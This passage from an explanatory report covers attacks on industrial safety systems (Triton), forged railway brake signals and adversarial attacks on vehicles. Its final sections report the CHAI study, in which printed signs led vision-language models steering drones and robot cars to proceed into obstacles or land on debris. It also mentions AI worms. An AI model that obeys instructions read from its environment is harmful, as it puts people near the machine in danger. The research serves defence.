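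The attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, which allows software changes. In its installation guides, Schneider tells users never to leave a controller in that mode, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) pointed out in an alert that December. The plant's safety thus depended on a security claim about the position of a switch, much like the claim about the press's stopping delay.

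### What Triton could have done, and who faces charges

According to the FBI, Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the SIS. They could have made it fail to act in an emergency while it appeared to be working normally. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the Aramco investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

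Disabling the SIS would not have caused an explosion by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes the US government's response team for industrial systems, which noted that a degraded safety system "will not cause a correctly functioning process to misbehave". The team warned of great damage if an attacker combined Triton with an attack on the process. Investigators at Petro Rabigh believed that the intruders had also breached the control system, so such a combination may have been within reach. The attackers' final aim remains unknown. Sources told E&E News that they had not meant to trigger the shutdown and wanted to keep hidden access until the right moment. (Other attackers may want the safety function to act, as with emergency braking by radio.)

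In 2018 the security company FireEye linked the attack with "high confidence" to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute wrote Triton itself. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on the institute (RFE/RL, *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*). In March 2022 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at TsNIIKhM. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists the charges as conspiracy to damage an energy facility, an attempt to do so, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two carry up to 20 years in prison each and the third up to five. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried and failed in 2018 to hack a US company with similar refineries. The law presumes Gladkikh innocent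 unless a court convicts him.

The indictment does not name the refinery. Hart Energy's *Russian agents charged targeting US nuclear plant, Saudi oil refinery* notes that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh. The choice of target puzzled some observers, because relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving. One suggestion was that the attackers used the plant to practise for other targets. If so, an analyst at Petro Rabigh could hardly have foreseen the attack by asking who wished the company harm.

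### The arithmetic of independence

Process engineers often use a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether a plant has enough protection. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protection fails to deal with it. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe Petro Rabigh.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Engineers call this a demand, because it requires the protections to act. An alarm tells the operators to reduce the pressure, and this fails 1 time in 10. The SIS then shuts the plant down, and this fails 1 time in 1,000. The expected frequency of harm is

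0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year,

or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an attacker raises the pressure, silences the alarm and disables the SIS. Both protections fail every time, so the frequency of harm from this cause is

0.001 × 1 × 1 = 0.001 a year.

That is a hundred times the figure for accidents, although the attack itself is a hundred times rarer than the ordinary demand.

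As with the two stop circuits on the press, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the protections are independent, and they are no longer independent if an attacker controls both. The SIS's rating of one failure in 1,000 demands may still be correct, since it describes random faults in a system that nobody has altered.

A more reliable SIS would barely help. If it failed one-tenth as often, the accident figure would fall to 0.000001 a year, but the total, including attacks, would fall only from 0.00101 to 0.001001, or less than 1 per cent. Halving the frequency of successful attacks would cut the total almost in half.

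The result also depends on how much the attacker controls. If an attack disables only the SIS and staff discover it after two months, the chance of a demand in that time is about 0.017. Two months is about as long as the attackers had between the two Saudi shutdowns. The alarm still works nine times in ten, so the chance of harm is about 0.0017 per attack. At one attack in 1,000 years, this adds 0.0000017 to the yearly chance of harm, about a sixth of the accident figure. Much of the danger therefore comes from an attacker's ability to reach the control system, the alarms and the SIS together. Quick detection limits the harm from an attack on the SIS alone.

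Shared equipment makes the combined attack easier. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a furnace protected by automatic temperature control, a high-temperature alarm and a burner trip. An intruder alters the trip and hides the change from the operators. When the furnace later overheats for an ordinary reason, such as a fouled heat exchanger, all three layers fail. The parallel with the 2017 attack is less direct than Capula claims, because the SIS at Petro Rabigh did stop the plant. The example still shows why a separate safety computer is not enough if the same network or workstation gives access to everything around it. Similarly, StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that a product combining control and safety functions may keep the two independent enough for random faults and still not be secure enough.

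### Whether an attack has a frequency

Nobody measured the figure of one attack in 1,000 years, and engineers disagree about whether such figures belong in the calculation.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill explain why methods for estimating failure rates do not work for attacks. In a reliability model, analysts assume that the plant stays much as its designers built it, components fail randomly and independently, and the people around it are honest. None of these assumptions holds for an attack. The data are also worse, because software vendors often keep flaws secret until they have a remedy, whereas accident investigators publish design weaknesses so that others can avoid them. An analyst therefore cannot know which flaws the plant contains, and the risk can change suddenly when someone discovers one. BSI likewise treats excessive reliance on generic tables of failure probabilities as a warning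 sign in complex digital systems.

The Triton case does not provide the missing attack rate. If, to use invented figures, 10,000 plants ran for ten years and suffered one known attack on a safety system, the average would be one attack per 100,000 plant-years. But that would mix plants that a hostile state wants to damage with plants that no attacker has heard of. It would also leave out unnoticed attacks, and Petro Rabigh's own engineers missed the one on their plant in June.

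The opposing argument is that leaving attacks out treats their frequency as zero, which is also an estimate and a worse one. Capula cites academic studies in which conventional hazard analyses underestimated risk because they excluded cyber causes. IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, gives this argument some support. *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System*, from exida, reports that the standard's security clause requires plant owners to describe the likelihood of security events as well as their consequences. The description of likelihood need not be numerical, however, so a plant could use grades such as "low" and "high".

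The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because StJohn-Green and Wetherill still want analysts to consider attacks. They want analysts to use LOPA to examine whether an attacker could defeat several layers at once, and to reconsider in hazard studies the situations once dismissed as not credible. A plant can do both without a reliable attack rate. In the illustration, the combined attack adds more risk than accidents do unless it happens less than once in 100,000 years. No evidence could support a rate that low for a determined attacker, so the engineers already know they have to deal with the attack.

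Estimated attack rates do more harm when people use them to justify doing nothing. If an analyst enters a rate of one attack in ten million years, the threat adds almost nothing to the total risk, and no operating record is long enough to prove the rate wrong.

### Removing the digital path

Consequence-first engineering does not require an attack rate. Engineers start with the worst events that could happen at the plant, such as a vessel bursting, and assume that a capable attacker can take over any computer within reach. They work out which digital commands could lead to each event, then change the plant so that those commands can no longer cause it. The US Department of Energy promotes related ideas under the name Cyber-Informed Engineering.

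Capula lists "inherently non-hackable mechanical protections" among the safeguards a plant may need when it can no longer rely on its control system or its SIS during an attack. A simple example is a mechanical relief valve, which has no software or network connection. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring, and then the valve opens and lets fluid out.

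Suppose the vessel in the illustration also has a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100. Harm from the combined attack falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 a year, the level the original calculation gave for accidents alone. Harm from accidents falls to 0.0000001 a year. Even if the true attack rate is ten times higher than assumed, the valve still prevents 99 per cent of the harm, so the engineers can justify it without settling the dispute about frequencies.

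The 99 per cent figure applies only to situations the valve can handle. Designers size a relief valve for the flows they consider possible, and an attacker may create others. StJohn-Green and Wetherill's example is an attacker who makes pumps set up oscillations while the sensors give false readings. A relief valve also does little for a furnace tube that weakens from heat at normal pressure. If the vessel contains toxic gas, the discharge needs somewhere safe to go. An employee with a spanner can also block the valve, so the plant still needs its locks and fences.

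Where a mechanical device won't work, engineers can restrict the digital connection instead. The FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out of the safety system but not in, so operators can monitor the SIS but nobody can use that connection to change it. Engineers still need some way to load new programs, so the FBI also advises connecting their workstation only to the safety network, scanning any disks or drives they bring to it, and raising an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. These restrictions sacrifice some convenience, such as remote maintenance by the supplier. Designers who put a simple monitor around an AI component similarly give up some flexibility in exchange for something they can check.

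### Standards and guidance in 2025 and 2026

The second edition of IEC 61511 appeared in 2016, before the Saudi attack. As Control Global's *Secure the SIS* explains, it requires a security assessment of the SIS and a design resilient to the risks identified, but gives little detail on how to carry out the assessment. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that it does not specify when to repeat the assessment, and argue that a newly discovered flaw should prompt a review regardless of schedule. The collected edition that the standard's publisher, the IEC (2026), released in February 2026 still contains the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment.

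IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is under revision. According to the draft scope published by BSI, if an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk, measures against it are essential in every relevant phase of the system's life. The draft refers engineers to security standards for most of the detail. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

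The main security standard for industrial plants is the ISA/IEC 62443 series. Under it, owners divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between them. A 2024 part requires owners to set up, maintain and continually improve a security programme, as Gas Processing News' *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity* (2025) reports. In 2025 the International Society of Automation added a technical report on day-to-day protection, which *Guidance on security protection* (2025) describes as combining technical controls with mature procedures and clear accountability.

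In 2019, StJohn-Green and Wetherill found no guidance in the 62443 series on integrating safety and security requirements. Capula now presents the series as a way to connect the two. The engineer starts with a hazard, identifies the attacks that could cause it, sets a required level of security, chooses controls to meet that level and collects evidence that they work. This sequence could supply much of the security argument for a safety case, but safety and security staff must first agree on the hazard.

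In *Cyber security*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats security as part of the overall safety of plants that could suffer major accidents. Its inspectors had used an internal guide, OG86, since 2017. In October 2025 two of them, Evans and Buttrick (2025), presented the ISA/IEC 62443 series as the new regulatory benchmark in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*. Capula gives 1 April 2026 as the starting date for top-tier major-hazard sites that need enhanced security. The changeover was still under way in September 2026, when the safety consultancy exida offered plant owners a seminar on it (*OG-0086 is being phased out*, 2026).

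Old equipment can stay in use long after new standards are published. Schneider released a corrected version of the Triconex controller in June 2018, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack. Owners of these older controllers have the same difficulty with updates as the nuclear plants have with their smart sensors.

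## Emergency braking by radio: when the safe state is the attack

Triton could have kept a safety system from acting, but an attacker can also disrupt a railway by making one act. A stopped train cannot run into anything, so railway engineers treat standstill as the safe state and make it easy to reach. On most trains, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe breaks or someone opens a valve, the pressure falls and the brakes come on.

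Radio also lets people who are not on board stop a train. A driver who sees a derailed wagon on the next track may have only seconds to stop trains whose crews she has never spoken to. The command has to work at once, for anyone entitled to send it, and on equipment that may be old or damaged. Requiring a password would add something else that could fail. Polish railways therefore use a function called radio-stop, in which a simple signal on the train radio, with no proof of who sent it, makes every equipped train within range brake automatically.

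### Poland, August 2023

On the evening of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast the stop signal near Szczecin in north-western Poland, disrupting 20 trains, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The state-owned company that runs the tracks said passengers had not been in danger, and traffic resumed within hours. Poland's Internal Security Agency joined the investigation because the broadcasts reportedly included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Anyone can play a recording, so this was weak evidence of Russian involvement. More unauthorised stops followed that weekend, and police in Białystok, on the other side of the country, arrested two Polish men.

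Nobody needed to break into a computer or alter any software to cause the incident, though news reports called it a hack. The trains braked as designed. A safety case for radio-stop would have included the claim that a train brakes when it receives the signal, and that claim held on every train. The missing claim was that only people entitled to stop a train can send the signal.

### The American end-of-train link

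American freight trains now carry a small radio device at the rear instead of a caboose, which was a staffed wagon. According to Trains' *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*, the device reports to the locomotive about every 40 seconds, and immediately if the train's status changes. It can also apply the brakes from the rear on command. This matters when something blocks the brake pipe, because a pressure drop starting at the locomotive may not get past the blockage. In 1996 a freight train with a blocked pipe ran away on Cajon Pass in California, and two of its crew died.

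In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a weakness in this link, numbered CVE-2025-1727. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* explains that the devices use a checksum to recognise valid messages, but a checksum does not prevent forgery. An attacker could stop a train suddenly or "induce brake failure". As of September 2025, CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness. An attacker cannot exploit it over the internet and has to be within radio range. CISA's suggested precautions are mostly standard advice about firewalls and remote access, which would do little against someone with a transmitter near the track.

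Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, told SecurityWeek that someone first reported the problem to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005. He found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to get it fixed. By his account, the AAR would not accept a laboratory demonstration and wanted real-world proof, although a real demonstration could have derailed a train. In 2016 the AAR publicly disputed an article based on his findings. In its reply to the 2025 advisory, printed in full in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, the AAR said that railroads are developing next-generation devices and have supported a government project to find weaknesses in equipment, but it did not discuss the earlier dispute.

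People also disagree about how hard an attack would be. Smith says that equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from a very long distance and that an attacker could shut down the entire national railway. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Butera's argument is convincing about a national shutdown, which would require transmitters in many places, but less reassuring about an attack on one train carrying chlorine through a town.

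The remedy is new equipment, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it currently plans no software fix because the weakness is in the shared protocol. In April 2025 the AAR selected a new radio standard, IEEE 802.16t, for the link, according to *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (2025) by Ondas, which led the standard's development and stands to profit from the choice. About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains need upgrading. SecurityWeek said this would begin in 2026, 21 years after the first report, but the think tank FDD (2025) and Smith, in IT Brew's *OT moves slow to handle threats and transportation is no exception* (2025), both gave 2027. During the changeover, old and new devices will probably have to work together, and a new device that still accepts old messages would keep the old weakness.

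### When stopping does harm

Whether a stop is safe depends on where the train is. In November 2000 a fire broke out on a funicular train in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria. It damaged a hydraulic line, the pressure fell, and the brakes came on automatically, as their designers intended. The train stopped inside the tunnel and 155 people died. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who can time a train's stop may be able to make it stop in a dangerous place.

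Stranded passengers sometimes leave the train before help arrives. When trains stood for hours near Lewisham in London during icy weather in March 2018, people climbed down onto tracks with electrified rails. A single forged signal can strand many trains at once, leaving staff to look after all of them with resources meant for one or two.

Sudden braking is itself dangerous on a long freight train. The drop in air pressure that applies the brakes takes several seconds to travel through a pipe two or three kilometres long, so the wagons do not all brake together. They push and pull on one another, which can break a coupling or derail a wagon.

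What staff do afterwards creates further risk. To get traffic moving, they may use spoken permissions and handwritten forms, which lack many of the automatic checks of normal working. After several false alarms, drivers may also start to doubt genuine ones, or a manager may order the receivers switched off, which would disable the protection without the attacker having to tamper with it. Similar problems arise when an automated car makes an emergency stop for no reason on a busy road.

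### What authentication would cost

Authentication checks that a message comes from an authorised sender. A radio can hold a secret key and automatically add a message authentication code in a fraction of a second, so the driver need not type a password. Managing the keys is harder. A locomotive from another country may have the wrong key, a key may have expired, or a repaired radio may have gone back into service without one. Any of these could block a genuine stop command.

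Some invented figures show how the two risks compare. A network has 100 genuine emergency stops a year, and one in five prevents a collision. If authentication blocks one genuine command in 1,000, it causes

100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02 collisions a year,

or one in 50 years. Without authentication, strangers send ten false signals a year. Each stops 20 trains, and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. That gives

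10 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.02 accidents a year,

which is the same. With only one false signal a year, authentication would do ten times as much harm as it prevents. But if better key management reduced the blocked commands to one in 100,000, authentication would again be clearly worthwhile. Nobody can measure the future rate of attacks, as the argument over layers of protection showed, but a railway can measure how often its radios reject a genuine command. Engineers can therefore make the most progress on key management.

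The conflict is much weaker for the American link than for radio-stop. Radio-stop has to accept a command from any driver or signaller nearby, including those with no previous contact with the receiving train. The end-of-train device needs to accept commands only from its own train's locomotive, and the crew could give the two devices a shared key when they put the train together. So the need for open access does little to explain why the American weakness lasted twenty years. It more likely lasted because replacing 70,000 devices is expensive and a standard shared by many companies is difficult to change.

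In both systems, authentication shows that a message came from an authorised radio, but not that there is an emergency. A thief with a stolen radio or an employee with a grudge would pass the check.

### The UK rail code of practice

The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* is guidance for British railway engineers and managers from the government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Bloomfield and three colleagues at Adelard wrote it. They derived its recommendations partly from a CAE structure whose top claim is that cyber security issues pose no unacceptable risk to the safety and resilience of rail transport, as Bloomfield and colleagues explained in 2018. A network full of halted trains contradicts this claim even if nobody is hurt, because the claim covers resilience as well as safety.

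Under the code, access to important systems should normally require authentication, but a note allows emergency shutdown without it if other controls, such as physical access control, limit access. Physical access control can protect a red button in a locked control room, but not radio-stop, because anyone within range can transmit.

Other clauses give conflicting guidance. Under one, a system should check the authenticity of all data from external sources. Under another, it should base safety decisions on external information only if the source is trustworthy, the information is verifiable, or the risk of ignoring it is unacceptable. A stop command is an obvious candidate for that last exception. The code's general rule is that safety takes precedence over security unless the risks of an insecure system are too great. This doesn't settle the matter either, since a blocked stop and a forged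 stop can both injure people.

In one of the code's own examples, which resembles radio-stop, a train automatically calls the emergency services when it detects a crash. If the system calls very readily, help is more likely to come after a real crash, but an attacker could also flood the emergency services with false calls. If the emergency services block unknown callers, they may reject a real call. NPSA offers no formula for balancing these risks, but recommends resilience, such as fall-back modes and a recovery plan.

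The code does specify what to write down. The organisation should state in its safety policy how it resolves conflicts between safety and security, and record each conflict with the decision and the reasons. The engineers should produce a risk assessment that covers these trade-offs and an assurance case that the product is adequately safe despite security threats. They should also state what they assume about attackers and what follows if those assumptions are wrong. For radio-stop, the railway might record that it will accept unauthenticated commands until a certain date, because too few locomotives can hold keys, and that it will monitor the radio channel for false signals until then. A reviewer could then challenge the date or ask whether the monitoring works.

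Some of the code's technical advice would have exposed the American problem early. It refers to EN 50159, a European standard for safety-related messages, which divides networks into closed networks under the designer's complete control, open networks where the risk of unauthorised access is negligible, and open networks where that risk is significant. Messages on the third kind need cryptographic protection against forgery. A radio link that a stranger can reach from beside the track would be hard to place in either of the first two categories. The code also warns that attacks become easier over time as people package the tools, so Butera's point about specialised equipment needs regular review.

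Backup arrangements also have to be safe and secure, including the spoken permissions and handwritten forms that staff use after a mass stop. The design should make it harder for a compromised component to lead people into unsafe behaviour, such as disabling a safety function. An engineer could cite this principle to oppose a plan to switch off receivers after false alarms.

The code leaves much to the judgement of the people who apply it. *Transformation of Cyber Security/Safety Assurance* (Bearfield, van Gulijk and colleagues, 2023) found no proven good practice for meeting safety and security design requirements together on a railway. An organisation that keeps a written record can still make a poor decision, but the record makes that decision easier to find.

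### The ERTMS assessment

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) replaces national signalling systems with a common one. In its radio-based versions, a control centre sends each train permission to travel up to a set point. An onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far, and it can also stop the train if radio contact fails.

Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the ERTMS specifications in *How Secure Is ERTMS?* (2012) and found that the system stops trains so readily that an attacker would find it difficult, though not impossible, to cause an accident. This also makes it easier for an attacker to halt trains at a chosen time and place. An assessment that counted only collisions would therefore have rated ERTMS well and missed the more likely attack.

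ERTMS does not stop a train for every error, however. In 2017, a driver on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales reported that his in-cab display was not showing the temporary speed restrictions needed to pass a level crossing safely. Bearfield and colleagues attribute this to failures in how several organisations had designed and delivered the software. No attacker was involved, but the incident shows that a train can keep running on incomplete data, and an attacker who could delete a speed restriction would not trigger the automatic stop either.

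A later paper, *The Risk Assessment of ERTMS-Based Railway Systems from a Cyber Security Perspective* (2016), describes how Bloomfield and colleagues assessed a national ERTMS implementation for the British rail industry. The engineers first describe the system, its surroundings and the decisions the assessment has to support. They identify possible attackers and refine their model of the system to the level of detail those threats require. They then do a preliminary analysis of vulnerabilities, consequences and existing protections, and use it to develop specific attack scenarios. They rank these by the capability an attacker would need and the damage that could follow. Before reporting, they review the layers of defence, test how far the result depends on uncertain assumptions, and propose further controls.

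The main product is a ranked set of attack scenarios with the reasoning behind the ranking, whereas the code of practice calls for a policy, a record of conflicts and an assurance case. The ranking can supply evidence for the assurance case. Halting 20 trains in open country with one transmitter would rank high for ease of attack and fairly low for harm. The same attack in a long tunnel at rush hour would rank much higher, and might justify introducing authentication there first.

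The detailed results are confidential because they could help an attacker. Outsiders can examine the method but cannot check whether it found the right problems or whether the British railways fixed them.

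## Self-driving vehicles and robots: attacks on what a machine perceives

The Polish trains braked because they received a false command. A self-driving vehicle brakes based on what its cameras and other sensors detect. An attacker who wants to stop it, or keep it from stopping, may only need to change what is in front of it.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) examined a modified Yamaha golf cart for TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project. The cart was meant to serve as a self-driving taxi on private land. It kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and braked for obstacles. A stereo camera estimated distances by comparing two images, and a lidar measured them with laser pulses. A trained model called YOLO found and labelled objects in the camera's images. The lidar was also part of a monitor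 that could brake for things in the camera's blind spot.

The cart's perception was unreliable even without an attacker. The researchers ran it on rollers in a test room and put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. YOLO often labelled the whole panel "bed", probably because of the white space around the car, and some of the laboratory equipment "fridge". Distance readings jumped from one frame to the next, so the cart sometimes braked for a stationary object at a safe distance. A single brake command stopped it completely. The low detection rate had not shown up when the researchers tested the same functions in a fully virtual simulation.

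They suggested that the cart should brake only after several brake signals in a row. If, for example, 1 per cent of frames produced a false alarm at random, three in a row would occur once in a million. But someone who holds a misleading picture in front of the camera can produce three false alarms as easily as one. Waiting for three signals also delays every genuine stop by two frames.

### Searching for hazards with guidewords

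A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a systematic method from the chemical industry for finding what could go wrong in a system. A team takes a diagram of the system and works through its connections one at a time, applying a fixed list of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late". "No" could mean that nothing flows through a pipe or that no picture arrives over a camera cable. The team records what could cause each deviation, what hazard could follow, which protections already exist and what else it recommends. The fixed list makes the team consider deviations that nobody would otherwise have raised.

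*Impact of security on safety*, guidance by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher published by the University of York, explains how to include attackers. The team adds malicious acts to the list of possible causes, brings in security specialists, and adds guidewords for security. The guidance does not name these guidewords, and the researchers used a standard set for the golf cart, so security entered that study mainly through the causes. "Replayed" would be a useful addition. A team considering a "wrong picture" might think only of a dirty lens, but the word "replayed" would make it ask whether someone could feed the detector yesterday's view of an empty road. A check on image quality would accept that picture because it would be sharp and realistic.

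The HAZOP is one part of a larger risk assessment. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018) is the road counterpart of the rail code of practice, and people at Adelard wrote both. The TIGARS researchers tried out PAS 11281 on the cart and set out the assessment in seven steps. It closely follows the method Bloomfield and colleagues had used for railway signalling, from describing the system to ranking attack scenarios and proposing further controls. The main addition is the third step, in which the team looks for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolves them and records the decisions.

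The researchers used the HAZOP to carry out only the fourth step on the golf cart, the preliminary analysis of hazards, causes and existing defences. TIGARS therefore produced a list of possible hazards but no ranking of attacks. The researchers assumed an expert attacker who knew the system in detail. They pointed out that once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one, study it and practise on it. Unlike a nuclear plant, which can try to keep its equipment out of strangers' hands, a car maker has no way to prevent this.

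### From the camera to the brake

The first connection the team examined carries images from the camera to the object detector. For one guideword, the deviation was that no image arrives. The team listed two causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens. In either case the hazard was a spurious emergency stop, because the cart stops whenever its cruise control fails. Two protections already existed, a cross-check against the lidar and an inspection before each test run. The team recommended adding two diagnostics, one to detect a dead camera feed and one to assess image quality.

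This entry covers both an accident and an attack, and the same checks help with both, but they do not remove the hazard. A diagnostic can detect that the cart has lost its view, but the cart still has to respond, and if it responds by stopping, anyone can stop it by covering the lens.

Other findings did not involve AI. Bloomfield and colleagues found that false data sent to the planner, a conventional program that sets the cart's target speed, could make the cart crash into obstacles that the lidar had already detected. An attacker could also use false data to choose when the emergency brake was triggered, and they noted that stopping in the centre of a junction could be hazardous. According to BSI, such messages are hard to block in ordinary cars because any device on a car's internal network can typically send a safety-related command that the others will act on. On the common CAN network,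 a message holds only eight bytes, which is too small to include a digital signature. A better defence is to divide the network so that the entertainment system, for example, can receive the car's speed but cannot send anything to the brakes.

Nobody attacked the golf cart, which was a research prototype that followed no automotive standard. The researchers expected production vehicles to be better protected. The HAZOP therefore shows that these hazards are possible, but not how easily an attacker could cause them. Several experiments have since tested this, at least for attacks through the camera.

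### Stickers on traffic signs

An adversarial example is a picture deliberately changed to make a trained model mislabel it, sometimes by changes a person would hardly notice. Many studies have printed adversarial examples and put them on traffic signs, usually to test models built for research. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving.

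Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to make a car overlook a sign. They had no access to the models inside the cars, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

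Five pairs, three attacks and two models gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs, both times against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

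Laboratory tests could also understate an attack's success rate. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20 per cent of the time in its original paper, but it never failed against this car. Published rates, whether high or low, therefore do not reliably predict how an attack will perform against a particular car, and a manufacturer cannot take comfort from a low one.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would fail all three about one time in sixteen, so some of the 28 may be less harmless than they look. Wang and colleagues also estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not by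 whether the car would have stopped.

Their most useful finding may be that, in three of the four cars, a sign the camera had detected for one second stayed in the system's memory until the car passed it, even if the researchers then hid the sign for a minute. An attack that makes a false sign appear to such a car therefore has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect it.

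If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in this way, the success rates of some attacks, reported as 50 to 90 per cent, fell to 6.6 per cent or less.

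Memory doesn't explain the whole result, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two of them had it. Commercial models may also differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to carry over. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars. By their analysis, false signs should be easier to produce, and a false stop sign could make a car that automatically obeys signs brake where nobody expects it. As with the golf cart's single brake command, a rule that makes a machine stop readily also makes it easier to trigger a needless stop.

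### Text that a robot obeys

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A robot can give the model a camera image and a question, such as which of two roofs is safe to land on, and act on the answer. Designers want these models because they can handle situations that nobody foresaw. The models can also read words in the scene, and they may treat those words as instructions because they receive their instructions and the camera image as parts of one input. This gives attackers a new method of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection.

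Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how often printed text could mislead such systems. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5, in three research applications: choosing a landing place for a drone, finding a particular car from the air, and driving. They prepared the text on one set of images and tested it on others. They also built a small robot car and placed a second one in its path, so the right decision was to stop. They put a printed sign on or beside the second car and counted how often the model gave the command to proceed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model produced the answer the attacker wanted.

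| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a car from the air | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

On the driving task, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign present, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points. That error rate makes the model unfit to drive even without an attack. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes when there was no attack but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, a more capable model is not automatically safer, because the skill that makes it useful also makes it open to the attack.

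In one robot-car test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle in its written reasoning and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the command to proceed on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe. A safety argument based only on how well a model detects obstacles would not have covered this failure. Another test simulated complete drone flights over two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of flights when there was one.

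These rates are much higher than those for the commercial cars, but the two experiments gave the attacker different advantages. Burbano and colleagues could query the model they were attacking, and they assumed that the attacker knew its task and standing instructions. Wang and colleagues had to work with substitute models. Signs that the attackers had not refined by querying the model succeeded less often. With plain lettering, the landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer that keeps its model and instructions private would make the attack harder, although a buyer could still experiment on the vehicle.

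None of the systems was a commercial product, and both models date from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about any vehicle on the road in 2026. They do show that the hazard is real for designs in which a general-purpose model's text output directly controls movement. Researchers are still exploring how far the hazard extends, and *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the idea to robots that handle objects.

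### Worms that could reach a vehicle

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, June 2026) described a prototype that uses AI to learn as it spreads, which its makers built to help people prepare for such malware. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, October 2026) reported research suggesting that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap, poorly secured gadgets. Ten days later, Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* extended the concern to cars and drones.

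That title quotes a security expert, and the words "could potentially" are important because the claim about cars is an inference from a prototype computer worm and Anthropic's warning about cheap gadgets. A worm that entered a car through its entertainment system would still have to reach the network that carries commands to the brakes. If it did, it could send the kind of false data that worried the TIGARS researchers.

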